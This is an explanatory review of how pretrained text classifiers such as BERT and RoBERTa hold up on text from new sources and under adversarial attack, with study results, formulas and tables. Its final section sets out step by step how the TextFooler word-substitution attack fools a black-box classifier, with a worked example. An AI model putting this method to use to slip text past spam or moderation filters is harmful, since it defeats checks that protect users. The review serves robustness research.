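# Pretrained text classifiers: robustness to new kinds of text and robustness to adversarial attack

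## Two kinds of robustness and three views of how they relate

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. Engineers fit a model to examples that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy as the share of new examples it labels correctly. That accuracy holds only for text like the training text. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the text changes, and the change usually takes one of two forms. The text may come from a new source, as when a classifier trained on film reviews has to sort restaurant reviews. Or someone may deliberately edit a text so that the classifier mislabels it, while a human reader would still give it the original label.

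A classifier can do well on new kinds of text and still be easy to fool with an adversarial attack. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on film reviews from IMDb. It labelled 94.0% of unseen IMDb reviews correctly and 92.1% of restaurant reviews from Yelp. They then ran TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes, and it succeeded in 85.0% of its attempts. This implies an accuracy of about 14% under attack, roughly 80 points lower than on the unaltered IMDb reviews.

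Classifiers of this type are still used alongside much larger chat models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the two on four datasets and found that small fine-tuned models were the better choice when cost and response time were considered along with accuracy.

### Pretrained classifiers and their tasks

A pretrained text classifier is trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from a large body of unlabelled general text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of those with a blank symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. BERT is a transformer, a neural network in which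 each word's internal vector (a list of numbers) draws on the vectors of the other words in the input. It came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million adjustable parameters.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, a developer adds a small output layer that turns the model's summary vector for a text into a probability for each label, then trains all the parameters, old and new, on labelled examples of the task. An hour of fine-tuning on one of Google's specialised processors was enough for any result in the BERT paper. A pretrained classifier is a model that has gone through both stages. RoBERTa, BERT's best-known successor, has the same basic design. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped the second pretraining exercise, trained for longer in larger batches, and increased the pretraining text from 16 gigabytes to more than 160.

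The older models in these comparisons start from word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. A classifier either averages the vectors of a text or passes them to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the words in order and updates a summary of the text so far. Word vectors are also learned from unlabelled text, but the part of the model that combines them into a meaning starts untrained and learns only from the labelled examples.

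Two tasks recur in this literature. In sentiment analysis, a classifier labels a review as positive or negative. The IMDb dataset contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers and SST-2 contains single sentences by professional critics, so researchers can train a classifier on one and test it on the other. In natural language inference, a classifier predicts whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For the premise "Two dogs are running across a field", the correct label is entailment for "Some animals are moving", contradiction for "The dogs are asleep", and neutral for "The dogs are chasing a ball".

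The first large inference dataset, SNLI, used image captions as premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) later introduced MultiNLI, which covers ten genres of written and spoken English but has training data for only five. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), a competition on MultiNLI, used a "matched" test set from the five training genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

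### Measuring accuracy on new kinds of text

A domain, in this field, is a source of text with its own habits. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is identical but vocabulary, style and local biases differ. In-domain accuracy is the share of correct labels on test text from the same source as the training text. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

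$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Out-of-domain accuracy, $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)$, is the same sum over naturally occurring text from another source, with the same task and labels. A natural shift is a change of source, topic or style that nobody designed to cause errors. The generalization gap is the accuracy lost in the move:

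$$\text{gap}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f).$$

The gap depends on the pair of sources as much as on the classifier. In Yoo and Qi's results, BERT lost 1.8 points when trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, and 8.0 points in the other direction. When trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it scored 85.4% in-domain and 90.6% on Yelp, presumably because the Yelp reviews were easier to classify.

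There is a further difficulty in comparing gaps. Models that do better in-domain usually do better out-of-domain too, so a higher score on new text may reflect nothing more than higher accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed subtracting the expected part. They plotted the accuracy of many standard image classifiers on a shifted test set against their accuracy on the ordinary one, fitted a trend $\beta$, and defined effective robustness as whatever a model scores above it:

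$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

The trend is a straight line only after each accuracy $p$ is converted to $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct label. The line is then $\text{logit}(\beta(p)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b$, with $w$ and $b$ estimated from the standard models. A similar pattern appears in language tasks. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models and found that in many cases in-domain performance alone determined out-of-domain performance.

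Effective robustness can mislead. A change to a model can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both the in-domain and shifted test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set. Effective robustness also depends on the choice of in-domain test set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared two groups of image models trained on different collections, and the group that looked more robust changed with the collection that supplied the in-domain test. The same problem affects comparisons between a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted chat model that never trained on the in-domain source.

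For text, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, trained each model on samples of different sizes and compared models at equal in-domain accuracy. One of their test sets, HANS, is a challenge set, built to probe a known weakness, rather than a natural shift. In SNLI and MultiNLI, sentence pairs that share most of their words are usually labeled entailment, but in HANS, predicting entailment from shared words is wrong half the time.

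### Measuring accuracy under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited or written to make a model err while the correct label stays clear to people. For classifiers, the usual way to produce one is a word-substitution attack, an automatic search that swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's label changes. The attack combines a source of replacement words, checks that reject replacements that damage grammar or meaning, and a procedure for choosing what to try next. The search has to be selective because, as Yoo and Qi note, a text of $N$ words with $M$ substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, or more than three quadrillion for twenty words with five substitutes each.

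The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. If $C$ is the set of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and $A(x)$ is the attack's edited version of $x$,

$$\text{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}[f(A(x)) \neq y].$$

Texts that the classifier already gets wrong do not enter this sum. Accuracy under attack does include them: it is the share of all test inputs that still have the correct label afterwards. An input survives if the classifier had it right to begin with and the attack then failed, so

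$$\text{acc}_{\text{attack}}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f) \times (1 - \text{ASR}(f)).$$

Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the classifier. TextFooler succeeded against the IMDb classifier 85.0% of the time, but Yoo and Qi's own attack, which applied stricter checks to its replacements, succeeded only 42.9% of the time. Both numbers also rest on the assumption that the edits are label-preserving, meaning that people would still give the edited text its original label. The formula includes no check for this, and Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) warn in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, that the assumption does not always hold.

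The survey puts both kinds of robustness under one formula, accuracy on test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. That is correct as far as it goes, but it hides a difference in what the tests ask for. Out-of-domain accuracy is an average over texts that people happened to write. Accuracy under attack is an estimate of a worst case. If $S(x)$ stands for a text and all its permitted edits, the quantity of interest is

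$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = y_i],$$

which credits the classifier with a text only if it labels every version correctly. One error among three quadrillion versions is enough to lose the point, and a sample of ordinary reviews would almost never contain that version. An actual attack may also miss errors that exist, so measured accuracy under attack is at best an upper limit on the true worst case.

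Some definitions of out-of-domain robustness also include a worst case. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* seeks the classifier with the lowest expected error in its worst domain, whereas *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) averages the error over domains. Both average the error over the texts within each domain, and neither searches for the most damaging wording of any one text.

### An invented example

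The following figures are invented. Classifier A represents an older model and classifier B a newer one. Both are trained on the same reviews, then tested on text from the same new source and against the same attack.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Out-of-domain accuracy | 80% | 91% |
| Generalization gap | 10 points | 4 points |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 90% |
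| Accuracy under attack | 18% | 9.5% |

B is more accurate on ordinary text from any source, and its gap is less than half of A's. Under attack, A's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% and B's is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. A company sorting reviews from a new website would want B, but one whose users benefit from evading its filter has reason to hesitate and may not want either classifier.

The trend line determines how much of B's smaller gap is explained by its higher in-domain accuracy. Suppose that A lies on the line and that the line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale. Then the odds of a correct label fall by the same factor for every standard model. A's odds fall from 9 to 1 in-domain to 4 to 1 out of domain, a factor of 4/9. B's in-domain odds are 19 to 1, so the trend predicts out-of-domain odds of about 8.4 to 1, or 89.4% accuracy. B scores 91%, so its effective robustness is 1.6 points. The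 rise in in-domain accuracy alone would have reduced the gap from 10 points to 5.6, which is most of the reduction to B's actual gap of 4 points.

The two attack measures can also rank models differently. If the attack had succeeded against B 80.5% of the time, it would have succeeded more often against B than against A, but B would still have had the higher accuracy under attack, 18.5% against 18%. A study that reports only one measure can therefore give readers the wrong ranking.

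### Three views

Researchers have disagreed for years about how the two kinds of robustness relate in real classifiers, and three positions have formed. Wang, Wang and Yang wrote in 2021 that researchers had hardly explored whether one kind carries over to the other. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, lists them as separate dimensions that overlap and interact. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) looked for a correlation between them in three models and found roughly none in the smallest, a negative one in the next, and a positive one in the largest.

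One view is that coping with text from a new source and withstanding a deliberate search for errors are different abilities, so progress on one is no reason to expect progress on the other. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar position, leaving adversarial examples out of its tests on the grounds that they are often remote from real-world performance. Someone who defends a spam filter might also treat the two as separate but care mainly about the attacks.

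A second view holds that both kinds of robustness have one source. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) argues mathematically that a model whose error barely changes under small changes to its input must also do well on data close to its training data. A less formal version attributes failures of both kinds to shortcuts, which are features that accompany a label in the training text without determining it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Jonny's movies are great", from which a classifier may learn to rely on the name as well as the praise. This flaw would then show up both on reviews of another director's films and when an edit changes the name.

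The third view is that the tests are misleading. Its main proponents are Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They argue that some popular pairs of training and test sources are too easy to reveal a weakness, and that some attacks achieve high success rates through edits that change the correct label or that a simple detector would catch. If so, part of the contrast between the two kinds of robustness comes from the tests, and researchers should correct the tests before trying to explain it.

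The three views lead to different predictions about what happens when a classifier improves. If both kinds of robustness have the same source, larger and newer models that do better on new kinds of text should also be harder to attack. If the two are separate, a model can improve on one measure and stay the same or get worse on the other, as B does. If the tests are misleading, the observed relationship should depend on which test source is used and how carefully the adversarial edits are checked.

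The three views differ more sharply on adversarial training, because it acts directly on one kind of robustness. Adversarial training uses inputs, or their internal vectors, that have been perturbed to raise the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Yi and colleagues' argument implies that this should raise accuracy on nearby new text. On the first view, accuracy need not rise and could fall. Someone who distrusts the tests would first ask whether the perturbed training texts still fit their labels.

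It is similarly unclear whether harder training data improves both kinds of robustness. In adversarial data collection, people write examples that a given model gets wrong, and developers add them to the training set. Another method filters out the examples that are easiest to predict. Where both kinds of failure come from shortcuts, training on data where the shortcuts fail should help with both. But it might equally tailor the new classifier to the old one's particular errors and make it less accurate on ordinary text, or produce gains only on test sets made in the same way.

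## Evidence that pretraining helps classifiers on new kinds of text

The best-known evidence is from 2020, when Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models, from simple word-count models to RoBERTa, on seven datasets. The pretrained models usually lost less accuracy when the source of the text changed. Later studies have mostly compared pretrained models with one another on harder shifts in the kind of text, where they still lose a good deal of accuracy.

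### The 2020 comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues created shifts between training and test data by splitting a dataset according to where its texts came from, or by pairing two datasets with the same task, such as SST-2 and IMDb. They split Yelp reviews by restaurant type, Amazon reviews by product type, MultiNLI by genre, and a reading-comprehension dataset by news outlet. They also split STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people scored for similarity. They trained each model on one source and tested it on the others without further training.

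The simplest model was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. The next group used word2vec or GloVe, two standard sets of word vectors, and either averaged the vectors or passed them to an LSTM or a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time. The pretrained models were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT).

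Each cell below gives the score on the training source, then the score on the new one. The first three rows show accuracy in per cent. The last two show the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's, multiplied by 100.

| Training source → new source | LSTM with GloVe | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
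| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 88.4 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
| Image captions → video captions | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 69.9 → 25.4 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

Hendrycks and colleagues highlighted the result for captions, where an LSTM's score fell by "over 35%" while RoBERTa's rose slightly. The fall was over 35 points on a 100-point scale, so the LSTM lost nearly half of its original score. But the task was to score similarity, not to classify text, and the differences between classifiers were smaller.

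The clearest of those differences appeared when models moved from IMDb's long reviews to SST-2's single sentences. The LSTM was half a point behind BERT Base on IMDb but 7.7 points behind on SST-2. Higher general accuracy can hardly explain BERT's advantage on SST-2, because the two models were almost level on IMDb. The evidence is weaker for models moved from SST-2 to IMDb, where a convolutional network with word2vec vectors lost 4.4 points, the same as BERT Base.

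The models hardly differed on restaurant reviews. Trained on reviews of American restaurants, the LSTM scored 0.4 points higher on Chinese restaurants and 1.2 higher on Italian ones than on American ones, while RoBERTa scored 2.2 and 1.2 lower. Gupta and colleagues later counted 14 domain splits as solved, and a split on which an LSTM loses nothing cannot show an advantage for pretraining.

In the MultiNLI results for natural language inference, BERT Base trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech. RoBERTa scored between 89.4% and 90.0% on all three. These small differences show that the models coped with a change of genre. However, all four models in the results were pretrained, so the results don't show whether an older model without pretraining would have done worse.

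Pretrained models also did poorly on some new kinds of text. RoBERTa lost 15.8 points between headlines and news sentences, and BERT Large lost 24.7. In predicting the ratings of Amazon reviews, from one to five stars, BERT Base transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can recognise text that does not belong to its task, and so decline to label it. They trained models on the film reviews in SST-2 and tested them on other text, such as newsgroup posts and sentences from translation datasets, treating low confidence in the predicted label as a sign that a text was foreign. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the foreign texts, the LSTM with GloVe vectors also flagged 85% of ordinary film reviews on average, compared with 31% for BERT Large and 43% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the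 best model on most of the domain shifts but was worse than BERT at detecting foreign text, so one kind of robustness did not guarantee another, even without an adversary.

The team ran no attacks, so its conclusion that pretrained transformers are "far more robust than previous models" applies only to natural shifts. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) also notes the gap between adversarial robustness and realistic tests on new text.

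### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the simplest explanation, that pretrained models are just more accurate, because higher in-domain accuracy had not reliably narrowed the generalization gap in their work or in earlier studies. They looked instead at model size, compression method, and training data.

Making the models larger did not reduce the accuracy they lost on new text. BERT Base lost 4.4 points from SST-2 to IMDb and BERT Large lost 5.3; in the other direction both lost 4.3. Larger versions of ALBERT showed no improvement either. BERT Large was still about a point more accurate than BERT Base on the new text in both directions.

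Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's outputs, sometimes made models less robust to new kinds of text. On the reading-comprehension task, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points between CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. On restaurant reviews, it held up as well as BERT. A developer who tests a compressed model only on in-domain text could miss a loss like the one on reading comprehension.

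More varied pretraining data seemed to help. RoBERTa was generally more robust than BERT Large, and its more varied pretraining text is one of the largest differences between the two. The comparison is suggestive at best, because RoBERTa also trained on more text, for longer, in larger batches, and without BERT's next-sentence prediction task.

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. GloVe's vectors came from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 280 times the roughly 3 billion used to pretrain BERT, yet the models built on GloVe were much less robust. BERT is probably more robust because its pretraining also trains the layers that combine words, which a GloVe model has to learn from the labelled examples alone.

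Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that the training task itself may help. BERT learns by predicting parts of its own input, and image models trained on similar tasks had been more robust in earlier work. Yi and colleagues later offered a mathematical explanation based on the model's stability under small changes to its input. Neither idea came with an experiment in 2020 that separated the effect of the task from that of the data.

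### How much in-domain accuracy explains

Two years later, Awadalla and colleagues examined the same issue using effective robustness, which measures out-of-domain accuracy beyond what in-domain accuracy predicts. Their task was question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They used SQuAD, which is built from Wikipedia, as the in-domain dataset and 15 others as out-of-domain datasets, with text that included news articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews and medical articles. Their models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters.

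Nearly all the models did worse on the new sources, and the fine-tuned ones followed one trend line regardless of architecture. Model size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families, which agrees with the 2020 finding. Scores barely dropped on new Wikipedia passages, but on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, better SQuAD scores brought only small gains.

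The models that did lie above the trend were ones that Awadalla and colleagues used without full fine-tuning. They gave these models either only the passage and question or a few solved examples as well. The second method, in-context learning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The best in-context model did about as well on the new sources as the best fine-tuned model, although it was more than 10 points behind on SQuAD. As the number of fine-tuning examples for the GPT models rose from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell.

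These findings limit the conclusions one can draw from the 2020 comparison but do not overturn it. The study of about 350 models included only transformers, with no LSTMs or bag-of-words models to compare them with. It shows that in-domain accuracy explains most of the variation among pretrained models. Testing whether pretraining itself adds robustness requires a comparison with the older models, and the near-tie on IMDb is still some evidence that it does. Question answering may also behave differently from classification.

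### Harder shifts

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. It keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds 15 test sets from other sources. The 19 fine-tuned models scored on average 20% lower, in relative terms, out of domain than in domain. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The scores of people who had seen a few in-domain examples fell from 87.1 to 80.1, though the human scores on three tasks were provisional.

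Results vary widely between tasks. In sentiment analysis, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% on reviews from new sources, above the human score of 92.4%. On the hardest task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, its score (a correlation on a 100-point scale) fell from 74.3 to 37.9 when the sentences came from high-school English exams, while people scored 59.0. Robustness in one task is therefore poor evidence of robustness in another, and sentiment analysis, the most common choice, is among the easiest. *GLUE-X* also includes HANS, the challenge set built to expose reliance on word overlap, so some of the average loss is not due to natural shift.

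Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that researchers had been choosing shifts that were too mild. They measured the similarity between datasets by using a sentence-encoding model to compute an average vector for each one and comparing these vectors. On a scale where identical datasets score 100, SST and IMDb scored 84.6, among the highest of any pair they examined, while Amazon reviews and SST scored 33.7.

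They then fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, to label Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but 75.2% on sentences from SST, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent.

Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark, BOSS, from the datasets on which a fine-tuned model lost the most, so these low scores show performance on hard shifts and not the typical loss. DynaSent includes sentences that people wrote to mislead a model, so its data collection was partly adversarial. The label "neutral" may also account for some of the fall, because IMDb contains only positive and negative reviews, while SST, the tweets and DynaSent also contain neutral text. Still, the loss is large on the tweets, which are ordinary text that nobody wrote to cause errors.

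Pretraining made the shift between IMDb and SST-2 easy. Yuan and colleagues criticise this pair for its similarity, and the shift is "too mild" for pretrained models. But the LSTM with word2vec vectors lost 26 points between the two datasets in the 2020 comparison.

The results on BOSS also do not fit a single trend line. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of parameters that fine-tuning could change, then plotted performance on the new source against in-domain performance. For sentiment analysis the plot was a straight line with a shallow slope, so the gap between the two grew as in-domain performance rose. For natural language inference it was often V-shaped. As performance on MultiNLI improved, performance on ANLI, a dataset that people had written to fool classifiers, first fell and then rose. The researchers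 suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as word overlap between the two sentences, and then learn the task itself.

One shift showed the opposite pattern. Yuan and colleagues built a set of toxic comments by running automatic attacks on ordinary ones, and models that labelled the ordinary comments more accurately did worse on the attacked versions. This is a single test set, generated by attacking a model, but the result is what one would expect if the two kinds of robustness were separate.

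### Wrong labels in the training data

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) studies robustness to noisy data, meaning training examples with wrong labels, so it does not contradict the 2020 finding as its title seems to. Mishra and colleagues randomly flipped up to 90% of the training labels in SST-2 and IMDb and measured how quickly the accuracy of ten models changed. The test texts came from the same source as the training texts, so the experiment involves no change of domain.

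On their measure, LSTMs were the most robust group and transformers came well behind. The measure ranks models by how steady their scores are, regardless of how high. The top-ranked model, which simply adds up word2vec vectors, went from 80.8% with correct labels to 80.5% with 30% of the labels flipped. RoBERTa fell from 94.9% to 88.7% but was still about eight points more accurate than the top-ranked model.

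The comparison between groups also rests on a doubtful figure. The summary table of Mishra and colleagues gives transformers 80.4% at the 30% level and LSTMs 82.9%, but their results for individual models show that 80.4% is the score of BERT Base alone. BERT Large scored 88.0%, and the three transformers averaged 85.7%, which is higher than either LSTM. The study suggests that the accuracy of pretrained classifiers can fall faster when labels are unreliable, but it is not evidence that they do worse on new kinds of text.

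### Whether larger models do better

The 2020 finding that larger models did not narrow the gap came from models with at most a few hundred million parameters. *GLUE-X* tested more models in the same size range, covering seven families in two or three sizes each. In every family, the largest version had the smallest relative drop in score. Most of the improvements were slight, such as from 21.9% to 21.0% for BERT and from 19.4% to 18.5% for RoBERTa. Yang and colleagues concluded that the type of model mattered more than its size. ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, scored 65.3 on the new sources, and BERT-large, with 335 million, scored 65.8.

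A study of prompted models seems to show a much stronger effect of size. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models 16 labelled examples of each class and asked them to label further sentences. The sentences came from two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. When the examples and the test sentences both came from SST-2, the smallest model scored 80%. When the examples came from one dataset and the test sentences from the other, it scored 54% or 44%, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. The second-smallest model fell from 91% to 63% and 61%. The second-largest fell only from 94% to 90%, and the largest stayed at 92% or 93%.

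The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of using a model. A fine-tuned classifier has already learned the task from thousands of examples, so its results on new text depend on how well that knowledge transfers. The prompted models had to infer the task from 32 examples. Wei and colleagues made this harder by replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so a model could not rely on the label names. The small models scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that they had not inferred the rule and that a small change in the text was enough to change their answers.

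The shift was also small, since the sentences in SST come from the Rotten Tomatoes website, as Yuan and colleagues note. Each score is based on only 100 test sentences, so differences of a few points mean little, though a fall from 91% to 63% is far too large to be chance. The experiment is good evidence that larger models of that period were better at learning a task from a few examples, but it gives no reason to expect that replacing a fine-tuned BERT Base with BERT Large will close the gap on a new website's reviews.

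BOSS compares fine-tuned and prompted models on the same shifts. The figures are accuracy in per cent. Both T5 models were trained on the full set of Amazon reviews, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from OpenAI, had only a few of those reviews in its prompt.

| Test source | Smaller T5, fine-tuned | T5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (in-domain) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
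| SST sentences | 75.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| Tweets | 49.9 | 50.9 | 65.3 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 77.2 |

The larger T5 gained little on sentiment, while the prompted model did much better on tweets and DynaSent. Fine-tuned models did better in-domain and prompted models did better on many of the new sources, a pattern similar to the one Awadalla and colleagues found. But on WANLI, a set of inference problems written with the help of GPT-3, the prompted model scored 49.5% and the small fine-tuned one 63.3%.

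### Whether the new text is really new

In the comparisons of fine-tuned models, a source counts as new if it is absent from the fine-tuning data, though it may still be in the pretraining data. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which contain few restaurant reviews. Later models learned from large crawls of the web, where reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb are public, sometimes with the star rating next to the text.

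Overlap between the pretraining data and the test data inflates the score when the test is meant to measure how a model handles unfamiliar language. The inflation is worst if the pretraining data includes the test examples with their labels, since the model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. For someone choosing a classifier, it makes no difference whether the model has seen similar reviews before, because familiarity with many kinds of text is a benefit of pretraining.

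This doubt most affects the results for large prompted models, including the GPT-3.5 figures in the table above. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, whose score fell from 78.4 in-domain to 66.9 on new sources, and advised caution because the test sets might have been in its training data. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the only confirmed shift for such models is one of time, and called for tests on data released after a model's pretraining data ends. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, from late 2024, instead states an assumption that both of its test sets were new to the models.

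More recent work has partly changed what "out of distribution" means. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, includes 9,592 sentences based on SST-2 in altered styles as one component of its out-of-distribution robustness score. Some have single words replaced, so that "do" becomes "doth", and others are complete paraphrases. The sentences are rewritten to make them new, on the assumption that models have seen ones like the originals in training. This avoids some of the overlap with training data, but the change of style is deliberate, and a model's score on these sentences does not measure how well it will label reviews from an unfamiliar website.

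The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, still lists a significant drop in performance on new kinds of text among the weaknesses of language models, but it cites a 2022 study for this. It also describes evaluation as fragmented, with no common benchmark. The detailed measurements above come from models that developers have long since replaced, the latest from the GPT-3.5 generation. They are good evidence about fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, which are still in use, but weak evidence about the accuracy of current language models on text that is new to them.

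## Evidence that pretrained classifiers still fail under attack

Deliberate attacks remove most of the accuracy that pretrained classifiers keep on new kinds of text. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced about one word in sixteen in IMDb film reviews, and a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. Older classifiers usually did worse under the same attack, so pretraining helped, but only a little compared with the accuracy lost.

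### How a word-substitution attack works

TextFooler, a program by Jin and colleagues, attacks the classifier as a black box. It has no access to the model's parameters or training data, but it can submit any text and read the predicted label and the model's confidence in that label.

TextFooler begins by finding the words that matter most to the prediction. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the confidence falls. For a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, let $F_Y(X)$ be the model's confidence in $Y$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of $w$ is

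$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If the deletion changes the label to another one, $\bar{Y}$, the score also includes the rise in confidence in that label:

$$I_w = \left[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\right] + \left[F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\right].$$

With two labels, the two brackets are equal, so a word's score doubles if removing it flips the prediction. The program sorts the words by score and excludes function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would damage the grammar.

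The program then collects up to 50 near-synonyms for the highest-ranked word. It takes the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Ordinary word vectors put "good" close to "bad" because they appear in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.

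The program then rejects any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. It rejects the candidate if the sentence's meaning has changed too much.

The program puts each surviving candidate into the sentence and runs the classifier on the result. If any candidate changes the label, the program picks the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most reduces confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if the program reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

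One of Jin and colleagues' examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target was an LSTM classifier. TextFooler ranks the words by submitting the sentence twelve times, each time with a different word missing, and sets aside function words such as "the" and "from". Suppose "contrived" ranks highest. "Engineered" passes the checks because it is close to "contrived" in the word vectors, is also an adjective and hardly changes the sentence vector. If the classifier still labels the review negative but with less confidence, the program keeps the change and moves to the next word. By the end, "situations" has become "circumstances", "totally" has become "fully", and the classifier labels the review positive. Most readers would still recognize it as negative.

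With 50 candidates for each of the eight content words, an exhaustive search would cover about 46 trillion versions of this sentence. On this dataset, TextFooler averaged 126 queries per review against the LSTM and 166 against BERT. It never reconsiders an earlier replacement, so it can miss a combination that would have worked.

### Accuracy before and after the attack

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT Base and two older models built on GloVe word vectors, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. They used 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets: MR (one-sentence film reviews), IMDb, Yelp, AG News (news items sorted into four topics) and a set of real and fake news articles. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

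| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| IMDb | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| AG News | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
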